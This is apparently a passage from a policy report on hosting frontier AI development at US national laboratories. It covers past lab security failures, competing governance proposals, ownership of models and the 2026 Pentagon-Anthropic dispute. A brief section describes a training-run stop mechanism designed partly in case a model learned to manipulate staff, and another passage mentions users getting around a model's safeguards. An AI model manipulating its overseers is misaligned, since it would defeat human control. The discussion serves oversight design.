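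The panel had few complaints about guards and fences. It found only a few cases in which an outsider could have forced a way in, and Los Alamos had more than four weapons for every security officer. But a foreign agent could probably apply for a visitor's pass and talk to staff. From the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, the number of foreign visitors to the main weapons laboratories rose from 3,800 to 5,900 a year, and visitors from countries the government considered sensitive more than tripled, to over 1,600. In fiscal year 1997 the department spent only $2.3 million of its $3.7 million counterintelligence budget. Computer security was also poor. According to Nextgov's *Report berates DOE lab security* (1999), people inside the system were still telling the panel about gaps a few weeks before it published its findings.

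The panel's main explanations were that many scientists regarded security as a nuisance and that responsibility for it was so widely divided that nobody could be held to account. Sandia alone had answered to nine security offices in the department. Using contractors made this worse, because the department had no adequate way to punish a contractor for poor security short of ending the whole contract. The department would have the same problem with an AI company.

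The panel thought some losses had been serious, but in most cases it found only "plausible inferences" about who had taken what. It warned that the full damage might never be known. A government site could also lose a model without anyone discovering the theft for years.

Government research can be kept secret despite these failures. The panel thought NASA and DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, had kept secrets respectably while doing excellent research. It recommended separating the weapons laboratories from most of the Energy Department's bureaucracy, and Congress responded by creating the weapons agency NNSA, which began work in 2000.

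### The break-in at Y-12

NNSA had its own embarrassing failure in July 2012. Three antiwar activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into Y-12, a plant at Oak Ridge that processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons (Liang 2012, *Security Snafu*). They cut through three fences to reach the building that holds the plant's highly enriched uranium, then defaced an outer wall and beat on it with a hammer.

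Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), a camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside, and others assumed the hammering came from maintenance workers. The first officer to arrive noticed the activists only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

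The inspector general blamed the contracts as well as the guards. The operating contractor managed the cameras and alarms, while a separate company employed the guards, so neither was responsible for the whole system. Federal officials knew about the backlog of repairs but said they could not step in, because NNSA had moved to a system in which contractors largely checked their own performance. The contractors' reports were so favourable that senior officials considered Y-12 one of their best sites.

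Most reviews of the laboratories criticize federal officials for supervising contractors too closely. Y-12 shows the danger of supervising them too little, at least for security, where a contractor's failures may go unnoticed until somebody exploits them. An AI company operating a government site would probably ask to be judged on results, but that is a poor test of security because the absence of any apparent incident doesn't show that the site is secure.

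NNSA suspended nuclear operations and gave the operating contractor 30 days to explain why it should keep its contract, according to Oak Ridge Today (2012). It also put the guards under the operating contractor, so that one organisation was in charge. But the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that soon afterwards an inspector found a copy of a security test in a patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it. By 2015 the plant had spent more than $50 million on upgrades and still had no proper way to manage its security systems together, according to an audit quoted in POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*.

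The activists never got inside the building, so their break-in is little evidence of how well Y-12 protected its computers. They also wanted to be noticed, whereas a spy copying model weights would leave no physical sign of a break-in.

### How secure are the companies?

AI companies have had security failures too. RAND counted at least one case before mid-2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. A court has since convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company had left two flaws unfixed for months that together would have let someone copy its most valuable weights. Other researchers told them that security at the leading companies had improved by early 2025 but was still far too weak to stop a state.

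A government site would protect only what a company moved there. A company that trained its models at Oak Ridge would still keep its payroll and customer records on its own systems, and its executives would still meet in San Francisco.

This evidence does not establish whether the companies or the laboratories are safer. Official investigators with access to secret files have examined the laboratories for decades and published much of what they found. Nobody has examined the AI companies this way, so the public knows mostly what the companies choose to disclose and what former employees say. The laboratories' worst documented failures are also more than ten years old. The July 2026 estimate that companies could reach SL3 in about a year implies, however, that at least some of them could not yet reliably stop a dishonest employee or a well-organised criminal group.

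### Putting AI companies next to nuclear weapons

A shared site could also create risks that neither the national laboratories nor AI companies face alone. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes this argument in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. The laboratories keep their nuclear weapons systems on isolated networks, but much of their other research takes place on more open ones. If AI companies worked there too, a hacker looking for a commercial model might also find information related to nuclear weapons.

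Each partner also gives spies another way to reach the data. Someone who could not get into Los Alamos might get the same data from a company or university that has access to it, especially if that partner has weaker security. This matters most for projects with many partners, such as the American Science Cloud, and less for a company that only rents an isolated building.

CSIS also worries about escalation. The United States might treat the theft of a chatbot as an ordinary crime, or ignore it if nobody could prove who was responsible. It would probably take an intrusion into a nuclear weapons laboratory much more seriously, and could retaliate before learning that the thieves only wanted a chatbot. The risk of retaliation might also deter some thieves. CSIS does not estimate whether this deterrent effect outweighs the danger of escalation, and it has no past case on which to base an estimate.

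The answer depends a lot on the site. The danger of confusion is greatest at Los Alamos and Livermore because they design nuclear weapons. Portsmouth is a former uranium plant with no weapons laboratory, and Argonne mostly does open science. CSIS favours continuing the partnerships, partly because AI could help find problems in the nuclear stockpile and detect intruders. It recommends sharing more intelligence about threats with AI companies, checking the identity of everyone who uses the Science Cloud's laboratory data, and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

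### Clearances and foreign researchers

Tighter security would slow hiring. In 1999, Rudman's panel found that background investigations could take years and that the backlog ran to tens of thousands of people. More than twenty-five years later, security professionals told Harris and Harris that the top secret clearance process was still too slow and overlooked useful information, some of it freely available. A researcher who waited a year for a clearance could miss several generations of models.

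Not everyone at a government site would need a formal clearance. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the government could run a narrower check, such as one for links to foreign intelligence services. This would be quicker and suit work that is commercially valuable but not classified. They also warn that excessive vetting could slow research and put off talented people, who can easily find work elsewhere.

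Restrictions on foreign staff could be more damaging. A senior researcher at one leading company told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at such companies were born abroad and that many were Chinese citizens. This is one person's estimate, and some of those born abroad will have become American citizens, who can hold clearances. But even if the true proportion is much lower, a site open only to citizens would exclude many of the people a company most wants to bring.

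The Manhattan Project faced the same choice and hired foreigners, including Enrico Fermi from Italy, Hans Bethe from Germany and Edward Teller from Hungary. Rudman's panel doubted that the United States could have built the bomb without such people. Fuchs was an immigrant too, and the panel wanted the laboratories to keep employing foreign scientists but to check them more carefully.

Harris and Harris also want to keep foreign talent, and propose expanding a programme that gives selected non-citizens limited access to secret work. But they stress that Chinese intelligence puts pressure on people of Chinese origin, including American citizens, often through relatives in China. Employers can use this pattern to identify who may need protection from threats, but it is very weak evidence that any particular person is a spy. Lee's case shows how badly investigators can treat someone when officials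 settle on a suspect too early.

### Less publication and outside scrutiny

AI companies already keep many of their training methods secret, so a secure site would change little about what they publish on making models more capable. Safety research could suffer more, because outsiders can learn from it and find its mistakes only if they can read it. A site that reviewed every paper before release would probably delay some and block others. The government could reduce the damage by letting safety researchers work outside the secure area with less sensitive models, though their results might not apply to the newest ones.

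Independent testers would also find it harder to get access. They might need clearances and might not be allowed to publish what they found. An employee who told a journalist about a dangerous model could lose their clearance or, if the information was classified, go to prison. Harris and Harris heard from dozens of people that some AI companies already filter what they tell the government. They recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and direct contact between government overseers and researchers.

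One advantage of a government site is that the Energy Department's inspector general can investigate the department's contractors. The inspector general published a frank report on Y-12 within about five weeks of the break-in. No public official has the same routine access to a private AI company. Moving AI development to a government site could therefore let official inspectors see more of it, but everyone else would see less.

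## What designs have been proposed for frontier AI?

Some proposals would let AI companies use the national laboratories while remaining independent. Others would merge all frontier development into a single government project. Most proposals specify who would run the work, but few specify who would own the models.

### The national laboratories as hosts

Daniel Poneman, the former deputy energy secretary, made the clearest case for hosting in an October 2024 memo, *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*. He rejects a simple Manhattan Project for AI, arguing that governments can no longer monopolise the technology because private companies own most of the intellectual property and make most of the investments. He cites an estimate that the business opportunity is worth $14 quadrillion, more than a hundred times the world's annual output, but admits it may be wildly overstated.

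But Poneman thinks that the institutions the Manhattan Project left behind could still help, for six reasons:

- The government has worked through companies since the wartime bomb project.
- The laboratories have done excellent science this way. Poneman credits scientists associated with the department with 118 Nobel prizes.
- Protecting nuclear secrets has become part of the contractors' culture.
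- Livermore, Argonne and Oak Ridge had three of the world's fastest supercomputers, along with the people who built them.
- The laboratories could support several competing companies and protect each one's property, as Idaho does for reactor developers.
- AI needs a great deal of electricity. Poneman cites projections that data centres' share of American power use would rise from 4% to 9% by 2030, and the department knows how to speed up new sources such as advanced reactors.

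The argument about electricity has held up best, since developers have come to Portsmouth and Paducah for their power and land. The argument about supercomputers was already weak in 2024, when xAI opened a data centre with more than twice as many AI chips as Frontier. The laboratories' record on secrecy is also much more mixed than Poneman suggests.

Poneman expects the laboratories to benefit too. They used to develop supercomputers in six-year cycles, but Nvidia and AMD have announced new AI chips every year, so he argues that the laboratories will have to adopt private technology to keep up. The department's 2025 deals with both chipmakers fit this reasoning.

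He also wants Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law like the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covering deployment, use and exports. The internet grew without such a law, and he blames this for some of today's security problems, which are expensive to fix afterwards. AI companies might find this model less appealing, because under the 1954 act the government still owned the fuel in private reactors.

### A public laboratory for testing AI

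The Federation of American Scientists proposes a National AI Laboratory, a new FFRDC for the Commerce Department. Its staff would measure what AI models can do, look for security flaws in American and foreign models, help develop international standards and advise on export controls. They would mostly experiment on models companies have already trained, and might train small ones. The computing would cost millions of dollars a year, whereas a single industry-scale model can cost hundreds of millions.

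The Federation describes two versions. A prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The full laboratory might resemble the Software Engineering Institute, a defence FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. Commerce already has a small AI testing centre, but the Federation thinks an FFRDC could attract more researchers by offering better pay and the freedom to publish. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up after the first announcement, long enough for several generations of models to be released and superseded.

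A testing laboratory would avoid most disputes over property, because the companies would develop their models elsewhere. A nonprofit such as MITRE, which already runs a cybersecurity FFRDC for the Commerce Department, could operate it with a much smaller conflict of interest than an AI company would have.

### Fighter jets, satellites and particle accelerators

Three proposals would have several countries develop frontier AI together, and each borrows from an earlier international project.

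In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with subcontractors from several allied countries. Allies that contributed more got more of the technology and earlier access to the aircraft. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

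The partnership's computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. The US government would make the main decisions after consulting the allies and companies, which could withdraw. Belfield thinks allies would bring money, talent and control of the chip supply chain. He also thinks they would make the project less frightening to China, because an American president could not easily persuade them all to join a surprise attack.

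The partners would begin with a pilot. They would commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, train one frontier model and then decide whether to pay for another. If the project went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips to it first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Belfield stresses that this would not ban private frontier development, but it would have nearly the same effect on a company that could not buy the chips.

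His case depends partly on cost. He expected a frontier training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which would strain even the largest companies. OpenAI now plans to lease about 8 gigawatts at Portsmouth from a private developer, so companies may be able to go further without governments than he expected.

The philosopher William MacAskill prefers the example of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes its history. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build the network with other countries. The President appointed three of its fifteen directors. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries formed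 Intelsat to own the network, which COMSAT managed.

The United States started with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. But important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the Americans needed the support of at least some Europeans. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. COMSAT hired other companies to develop the satellites. By 1969, the network covered every inhabited continent.

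The Americans had obtained these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took the management away from COMSAT. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. A company that agreed to manage an international AI project could likewise lose its favourable terms.

MacAskill applies the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes an international project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps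 three to ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and could decide most questions alone. For major decisions, such as when to release a model, it would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would together own only 15%, so MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founding government would hold part of the encrypted model weights and have access to a switch that shuts down the data centres.

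The shutdown switches could conflict with security. Leaders in nine capitals would need either a remote connection to the data centres, which an attacker might exploit, or a trusted official at every site. MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

People also often call for a "CERN for AI," named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries built because none of them could afford its accelerators alone. Belfield sees two useful similarities. Frontier AI also needs very expensive shared machines, and CERN's members could decide on each new accelerator separately. But CERN does open science with little military use, and geopolitical rivals have worked together there. He thinks espionage would make such cooperation on frontier AI impossible between the United States and China.

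*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project without the United States or China, drawing on the examples of CERN, Intelsat and the aircraft maker Airbus. The project would unite "bridge powers," countries with strong AI researchers but too little computing capacity to compete alone. The paper estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Researchers would work together at a few core sites, and members could contribute money, computers, data or staff.

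The group, which includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, mainly argues that a country relying on American or Chinese models could be cut off from them. The project would only partly solve this, because it would still need American chips. The group's evidence on talent is also weaker than it sounds. The group reports that 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but this count includes people who left those countries long ago for well-paid jobs in California.

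### Taking over the companies

Charles Jennings, who once ran an AI company that worked with Caltech and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, called for partial nationalisation in a 2023 essay for Politico, *There's Only One Way To Control AI*. He proposed that a new "Humane AI Commission" of experts control the most advanced models, which he compares to nuclear reactors. He thinks that leaving AI to the market would be "like Truman entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse," that a pause would mainly help China, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow.

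Truman did something similar when he asked AT&T to run Sandia. Jennings also says that Roosevelt temporarily nationalised parts of General Motors and the Kaiser shipyards, but these companies mostly worked under contract, often in plants and shipyards that the government had paid for. Jennings's precedents therefore support contractor operation at least as well as nationalisation.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose that the government take over the two companies only if investors give up on them. They point out that frontier models are expensive, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are nearly as good. After the takeover, the government would split the companies. Researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, and public utilities, some of them local or regional, would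 run the data centres.

Schneier and Sanders also want to set pay at civil service levels, which would give up one of the main advantages of a contractor-run laboratory. They accept that some staff would leave for any private companies that could still pay more. The government might then have the computers and the current models but few of the people who could build the next ones.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that companies should instead develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. The US government could still regulate the companies, and even stop them from training more advanced models, but it would promise not to nationalise them. The companies might also put data centres in several countries to make seizure harder. Bostrom points out that an American government project would exclude about 96% of the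 world's population from ownership.

Wide ownership would not necessarily mean wide control, however. In Bostrom's own illustration, founders could hold special shares with a thousand votes each.

### Stopping a training run

Harris and Harris designed their national project mainly to keep out spies and saboteurs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how a single American project could avoid building something dangerous, but takes no position on whether the government should centralise development.

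Under this design, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately by contacting a designated colleague, who would carry out the order. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the decision within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. An expert board would have the final say on whether to resume.

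The idea comes partly from Toyota, whose factory workers can stop a production line if they see a fault. A saboteur could abuse the same power, which is one reason to require senior approval for longer pauses. The President could also order a halt, but only through the designated colleague, because the data centre would have no outside connection.

The board would also vote at four points in each model's development: before and after the main training, before anyone used the model internally, and before it got access to new systems or data. Each time, the technical staff would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board legal authority. The existing safety board for the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites can only make recommendations, which the department may reject.

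Hastings-Woodhouse expects that researchers often could not prove a very advanced model safe, so pauses would probably be necessary. Pausing would be harder than promising to pause, because the leaders of a single project would still worry about China, even if they no longer had to worry about American competitors.

### Who would own the models?

The table compares the designs in rough order of state control. "Not stated" means that the proposal leaves the question open.

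| Design | Site owner | Operator | Model owner | Private frontier work outside? | Who can stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Companies | Companies | Companies | Yes, unless one company gets special status | The company or its host government |
| Hosting at national laboratories | Mostly the US government | Laboratory contractors | Not stated, but companies keep their property | Yes | Not stated |
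| National AI Laboratory | Not stated | A contractor | Companies own the models it tests | Yes | Does not train frontier models |
| Allied partnership | The partnership | Companies, led by the US government | Not stated | Yes at first, but chips may run short | Mainly the US government |
| Intelsat for AGI | Not stated | Companies under contract | The international project | Only with the project's permission | Members by vote, or founders with a switch |
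| Bridge-power project | Mostly member countries | The partnership | Founders decide | Yes | Not stated |
| Humane AI Commission | Not stated | The commission | Not stated | Probably not for the most advanced models | Presumably the commission |
| Nationalising failed companies | Public bodies | Public bodies | Presumably the public | Yes | Not stated |
| Single US project | Not stated | The government, with contractors | Not stated | Possibly not | Technical staff, the board or the President |

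MacAskill gives the firmest answer on ownership. His draft treaty would give the international project all the intellectual property from its work, including the models, and a two-thirds vote could later transfer rights to a company. Much like DuPont at Hanford, the company that trained the model would be paid for its work but have no product to sell. The draft does not settle what happens if the company starts from a model it already owns.

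The original Intelsat gave its members free access to all its inventions and technical data. This would be a serious drawback for AI, because nine governments and their contractors would know the training methods.

Abecassis and colleagues propose protecting the intellectual property each participant already owns and sharing what the participants develop together. Their proposal explicitly covers trade secrets. It leaves the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them.

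Belfield describes how the models would reach users but doesn't say who would own them. The partnership could offer access over the internet, or pass the weights to licensed companies and agencies that would adapt the models and sell access in their own countries. He compares this to a central plant that supplies enriched uranium to power stations. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or trained the model to do dangerous things. Their job would be harder than that of nuclear inspectors, because copying a file is much easier than diverting uranium.

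Poneman promises to protect each company's property but gives no terms. He does not say whether a company would run a site or work there as a guest, or who would own a model that laboratory scientists helped improve. The Genesis Mission's sample agreements now cover ownership and secrecy in much more detail than his memo, but the Energy Department wrote them for research projects costing a few million dollars.

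The proposals by Jennings, by Schneier and Sanders, and by Hastings-Woodhouse do not specify intellectual property terms. If the government bought a bankrupt AI company, it would normally acquire the model weights with the company's other assets. But Schneier and Sanders want public models to use only properly licensed training data, so the government might have to retrain the models it acquired.

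### How likely is a government-led project?

For *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy to estimate the chance that a government-led project would develop "AIR-10", the first AI system to make research on better AI algorithms ten times faster. The participants had to assume that someone would develop AIR-10 in the United States by the end of 2035.

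The forecasters counted a project as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. Poneman's version of hosting would therefore probably not count. If a company trained its own model at Oak Ridge and the government got no copy, the forecasters would have to classify the project as private development.

The online workshop lasted three hours. Participants first made their own estimates, then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms, along with data on 35 earlier American technologies. After a discussion, they made their final estimates, which the organisers averaged without asking the group to agree.

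The average was 34%, divided among five forms:

| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| One government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalisation of a company during development | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% |

Participants favoured a consortium partly because it would not require the government to choose one winner among the companies and might need less money from Congress. But the consortium category covered any mixture of public and private laboratories, and this breadth raised its share of support. Some participants doubted that rival companies could work together.

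The 4% estimate for a government laboratory is the most relevant to the GOCO model, since the definition included contractor-run sites such as Livermore. Four participants thought these laboratories were too far behind the companies in computing and talent to get there first. But a GOCO laboratory could also take part in a consortium, so the total chance that one would be involved could be higher than 4%.

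The participants were very unsure, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%. The policy experts gave a higher average estimate (40%) than the forecasters (28%). The discussion changed few minds. The historical data did not settle much either, because the answer depended on which technologies people compared with AI. For example, the government had led 78% of the very expensive projects in the data but only 23% of the important AI developments.

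The 34% average came from only eleven people, so one or two different guests could have moved it by several points. It suggests that informed people took a government-led project seriously but did not expect one. Four of the eleven argued that if AIR-10 came within a few years, the government would be too slow to organise a project in time. The United States still had no publicly known project of this kind in early December 2026, which makes their argument stronger now than in 2025.

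## What are the arguments for and against hosting AI development this way?

The main argument for hosting is that it could give the public some control over a dangerous technology without the government taking over the companies. Critics doubt that the government could provide enough computing power, attract the right people or use its new influence fairly. Much of the disagreement depends on the level of hosting people have in mind. A land lease avoids most of the objections but gives the government little control.

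### Would a host control its tenants?

A government that provides a company's site or computers can set conditions that it would otherwise need a law to impose. It could require the company to report accidents, to let inspectors watch safety tests or to give notice before training a much larger model.

A host may also notice problems that outsiders miss. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because it believed that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites public reports that Amazon's cloud business, which supplies computing to Anthropic, had alerted officials. A public host could be in a similar position to warn the government.

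How much the government would see depends on the level of hosting. It would routinely see a company's unreleased work only if the company developed its model inside the facility, so the case for public control depends mostly on hosting full development.

The host could also come to depend on its tenants. At the price per gigawatt that investors plan to pay at Paducah, the 8 gigawatts that OpenAI wants at Portsmouth would cost about $440 billion. Officials could not easily evict a tenant with that much equipment on the site, especially if the surrounding county relied on the tenant's taxes. The tenant could not easily leave either, so each side would have some power over the other.

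The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites the economist Alfred Kahn's 1971 warning that a commission responsible for a public utility industry's performance comes to "identify the interest of the public with that of the existing companies". An Energy Department office responsible for making an AI campus succeed could easily do the same. The government can reduce this danger by settling the conditions before construction starts, while it can still choose another tenant, and by having a different agency inspect the tenants.

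### Can government computers keep up?

Companies now build much larger supercomputers than those at the national laboratories, which supporters of hosting often mention. Electrical power is a convenient way to compare the machines, because companies announce the power of their data centres more often than the number of chips. The table assumes that Solstice, the largest machine in Argonne's partnership with Nvidia and Oracle, will need 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking.

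| Machine or campus | Power | Compared with Solstice |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | About 0.02 GW | One-tenth |
| Solstice, Argonne (planned) | About 0.2 GW | Same |
| OpenAI's first phase at Portsmouth (due in 2028) | 0.8 GW | 4 times |
| OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas (full design) | 1.2 GW | 6 times |
| OpenAI's whole lease at Portsmouth (planned) | About 8 GW | 40 times |

The real gap will probably be wider, because the later data centres will have newer chips, which do more work with the same electricity.

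The difference in spending is just as large. Early in 2026, Amazon told investors that it expected to make about $200 billion in capital investments that year. Alphabet expected $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Using the midpoint of each range, the total is about $505 billion. That is ten times the Energy Department's budget and about a thousand times the most that the Senate committee's draft would give the Genesis Mission for 2027. Some of Amazon's investment is in warehouses, but even half the total would far exceed both government figures.

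Glenn Lockwood, who worked on government supercomputers as a contractor before joining the AI industry, thinks the government should not try to compete with it. His *A critique of the call for public AI* responds to a September 2024 report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, which called for the government to build its own version of the whole AI industry, from data centres to finished applications. Lockwood argues that the government has been a great innovator where there was little commercial interest, as with the moon landings and nuclear weapons. AI is already part of profitable products, so he sees no reason to expect government involvement to speed up its development.

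Lockwood also doubts that the laboratories' machines are reliable enough. Researchers have reported using them to train a trillion-parameter model for a few steps, but he would like to see a leading government supercomputer complete a full training run, which takes far longer and is delayed by every failure.

Budget disputes are another risk. Lockwood remembers a time when Congress failed to pass a budget and his employer, a contractor, had to cover his salary. A stoppage at an AI data centre would be far more expensive. At $3 an hour per chip, a plausible commercial price, a machine with 100,000 chips provides about $7.2 million of computing a day. Shutting it down for 43 days, the length of the federal shutdown in autumn 2025, would waste about $310 million. Laboratories can often keep working for a while on money left from earlier years, so the actual loss might be smaller.

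These are strong objections to training frontier models on computers that the government buys and runs. They hardly apply to a private data centre on public land, where the company supplies the money and the machines. They also matter less for joint research, which rarely needs the largest computer in the world. Lockwood does not criticise contractor-run laboratories. He thinks they have worked successfully with technology companies for decades, and complains that the Vanderbilt report ignores them.

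A government that pooled the leading companies' computers could in theory train a larger model than any of them could alone. But it would need most of those companies to agree, and a company already ahead would have little reason to.

### Could a laboratory hire the people?

Pay at the laboratories falls between the civil service and the AI companies. The federal pay cap that the Federation of American Scientists uses for comparison was about $197,000 in 2026. A senior AI researcher who earns five times that makes almost $1 million. A contractor can pay more than the cap, but in 2025 the government would generally reimburse no more than about $671,000 a year per employee. Agencies can make narrow exceptions to this limit for scientists and other specialists.

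| | Federal employees | Laboratory contractor | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay limit | About $197,000 for most | About $671,000 reimbursed; the contractor can add its own money | Whatever investors will fund |
| Shares in the employer | No | Usually none | Often a large part of pay |
| Hiring | Civil service rules; about 100 days on average | The contractor's own rules, plus site access checks | The company's own rules |

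The difference in shares may matter more than the difference in salary. An operating contractor earns only a limited fee, so its shares would not make a researcher rich.

Lockwood thinks that money alone would not solve the problem. He says the government would have to offer competitive total pay, a clear and compelling mission, and a workplace that supports its best people. He especially doubts it could offer the last, because government decides slowly by consensus and can do little about a bad employee who demoralises everyone else. Part of this criticism is about the civil service and applies less to contractors.

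China's government may face a similar problem despite its greater power over companies. The Cairo Review argues that a Chinese AI company under state ownership could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to the state's computers. It presents this as one reason Beijing prefers to steer its AI companies through planning, data rules and access to computing.

The talent objection applies mainly when a laboratory or its contractor has to hire the researchers who develop a model. A guest company brings its own staff and pays them as usual, and a company that leases land does not need to put its researchers there. Joint research carries a smaller risk for the laboratory. Its scientists would spend months working alongside a company that could hire them away at several times their salary.

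### Small companies and large ones

Shared facilities could help companies that cannot afford their own computers. If the Energy Department reserved a tenth of Solstice, or 10,000 chips, for small AI companies, a month of that computing time would be worth about $22 million at $3 an hour per chip. A start-up could use the time to train a specialised model or test a new method, but it would not be enough to catch up with OpenAI.

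Private data centres on public land favour large companies, because the developer or tenant has to finance the project. OpenAI is the only AI tenant announced for the department's sites. Lockwood wonders what an "innovative start-up" could mean in a business where one data centre costs billions of dollars.

R Street fears that companies close to the government would use its protection to keep competitors out. It cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American airlines' routes and prices. Kahn, whom President Carter put in charge of the board in the 1970s, concluded that it had become so protective of the airlines that it should be abolished. The comparison is imperfect, because the board could keep new airlines out of the market, while a public laboratory could not stop anyone from building a data centre elsewhere.

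The government could make hosting fairer by publishing its prices, choosing tenants through open competitions and reserving some computing time for new companies. The laboratories already hold competitions for time on their largest computers, but mostly for public research. They would need different rules for commercial work, because scientists can compare two fusion projects more easily than they can judge which start-up deserves to succeed.

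Hosting affects competition at every level, but least when a laboratory only runs a finished model. Even then, the supplier gains experience with government users that its rivals lack. The effect would be greatest if all full development took place at a single site, because whoever controlled admission would decide which companies could compete.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Frontier AI gives a few company heads a great deal of power. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares their position with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. One person can decide to release a model that others might later use to attack vital infrastructure or develop biological weapons. Hosting could check this power by giving officials a say before release. But it could also give the president more power over the companies, and a 2026 dispute shows why that might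 worry them.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept them. Anthropic refused.

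On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, and President Trump banned the company's products across the government. Anthropic says the supply chain decision cost it billions of dollars in business.

Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and she blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one, on 25 September in a separate case under a different law.

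*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority of the appeals panel in Washington thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to stop it from doing military work. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, based on its record in similar cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

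Both sides had a reasonable concern. An army needs to know that its equipment will work in a crisis, and a company may not want its model to choose targets when it thinks the model is too unreliable. But the Pentagon did much more than buy from someone else. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, point out in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* that the Pentagon could simply have cancelled the contract.

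The dispute also weakens one of Lockwood's arguments. He wrote in his critique that he could not think of a major technology company that had withheld an important product from the government over a political disagreement, and he doubted that a successful company ever would. Anthropic did not withdraw Claude, but it gave up a large customer to keep its restrictions.

If Anthropic had been training its next model on a government computer in March 2026, the administration would have had one more way to put pressure on it. A company in the middle of a training run could lose months of work if officials cut off its access, and nearly nine months after Hegseth's decision the courts had not settled the dispute. A prudent company would therefore want the right to finish a run, remove its weights and take disagreements to an independent arbitrator. These protections matter most for full development.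 A company using a private data centre on public land is less exposed because it or the centre's developer owns the machines, though the centre still needs the land. If a laboratory stops using a finished model, the company loses only a customer.

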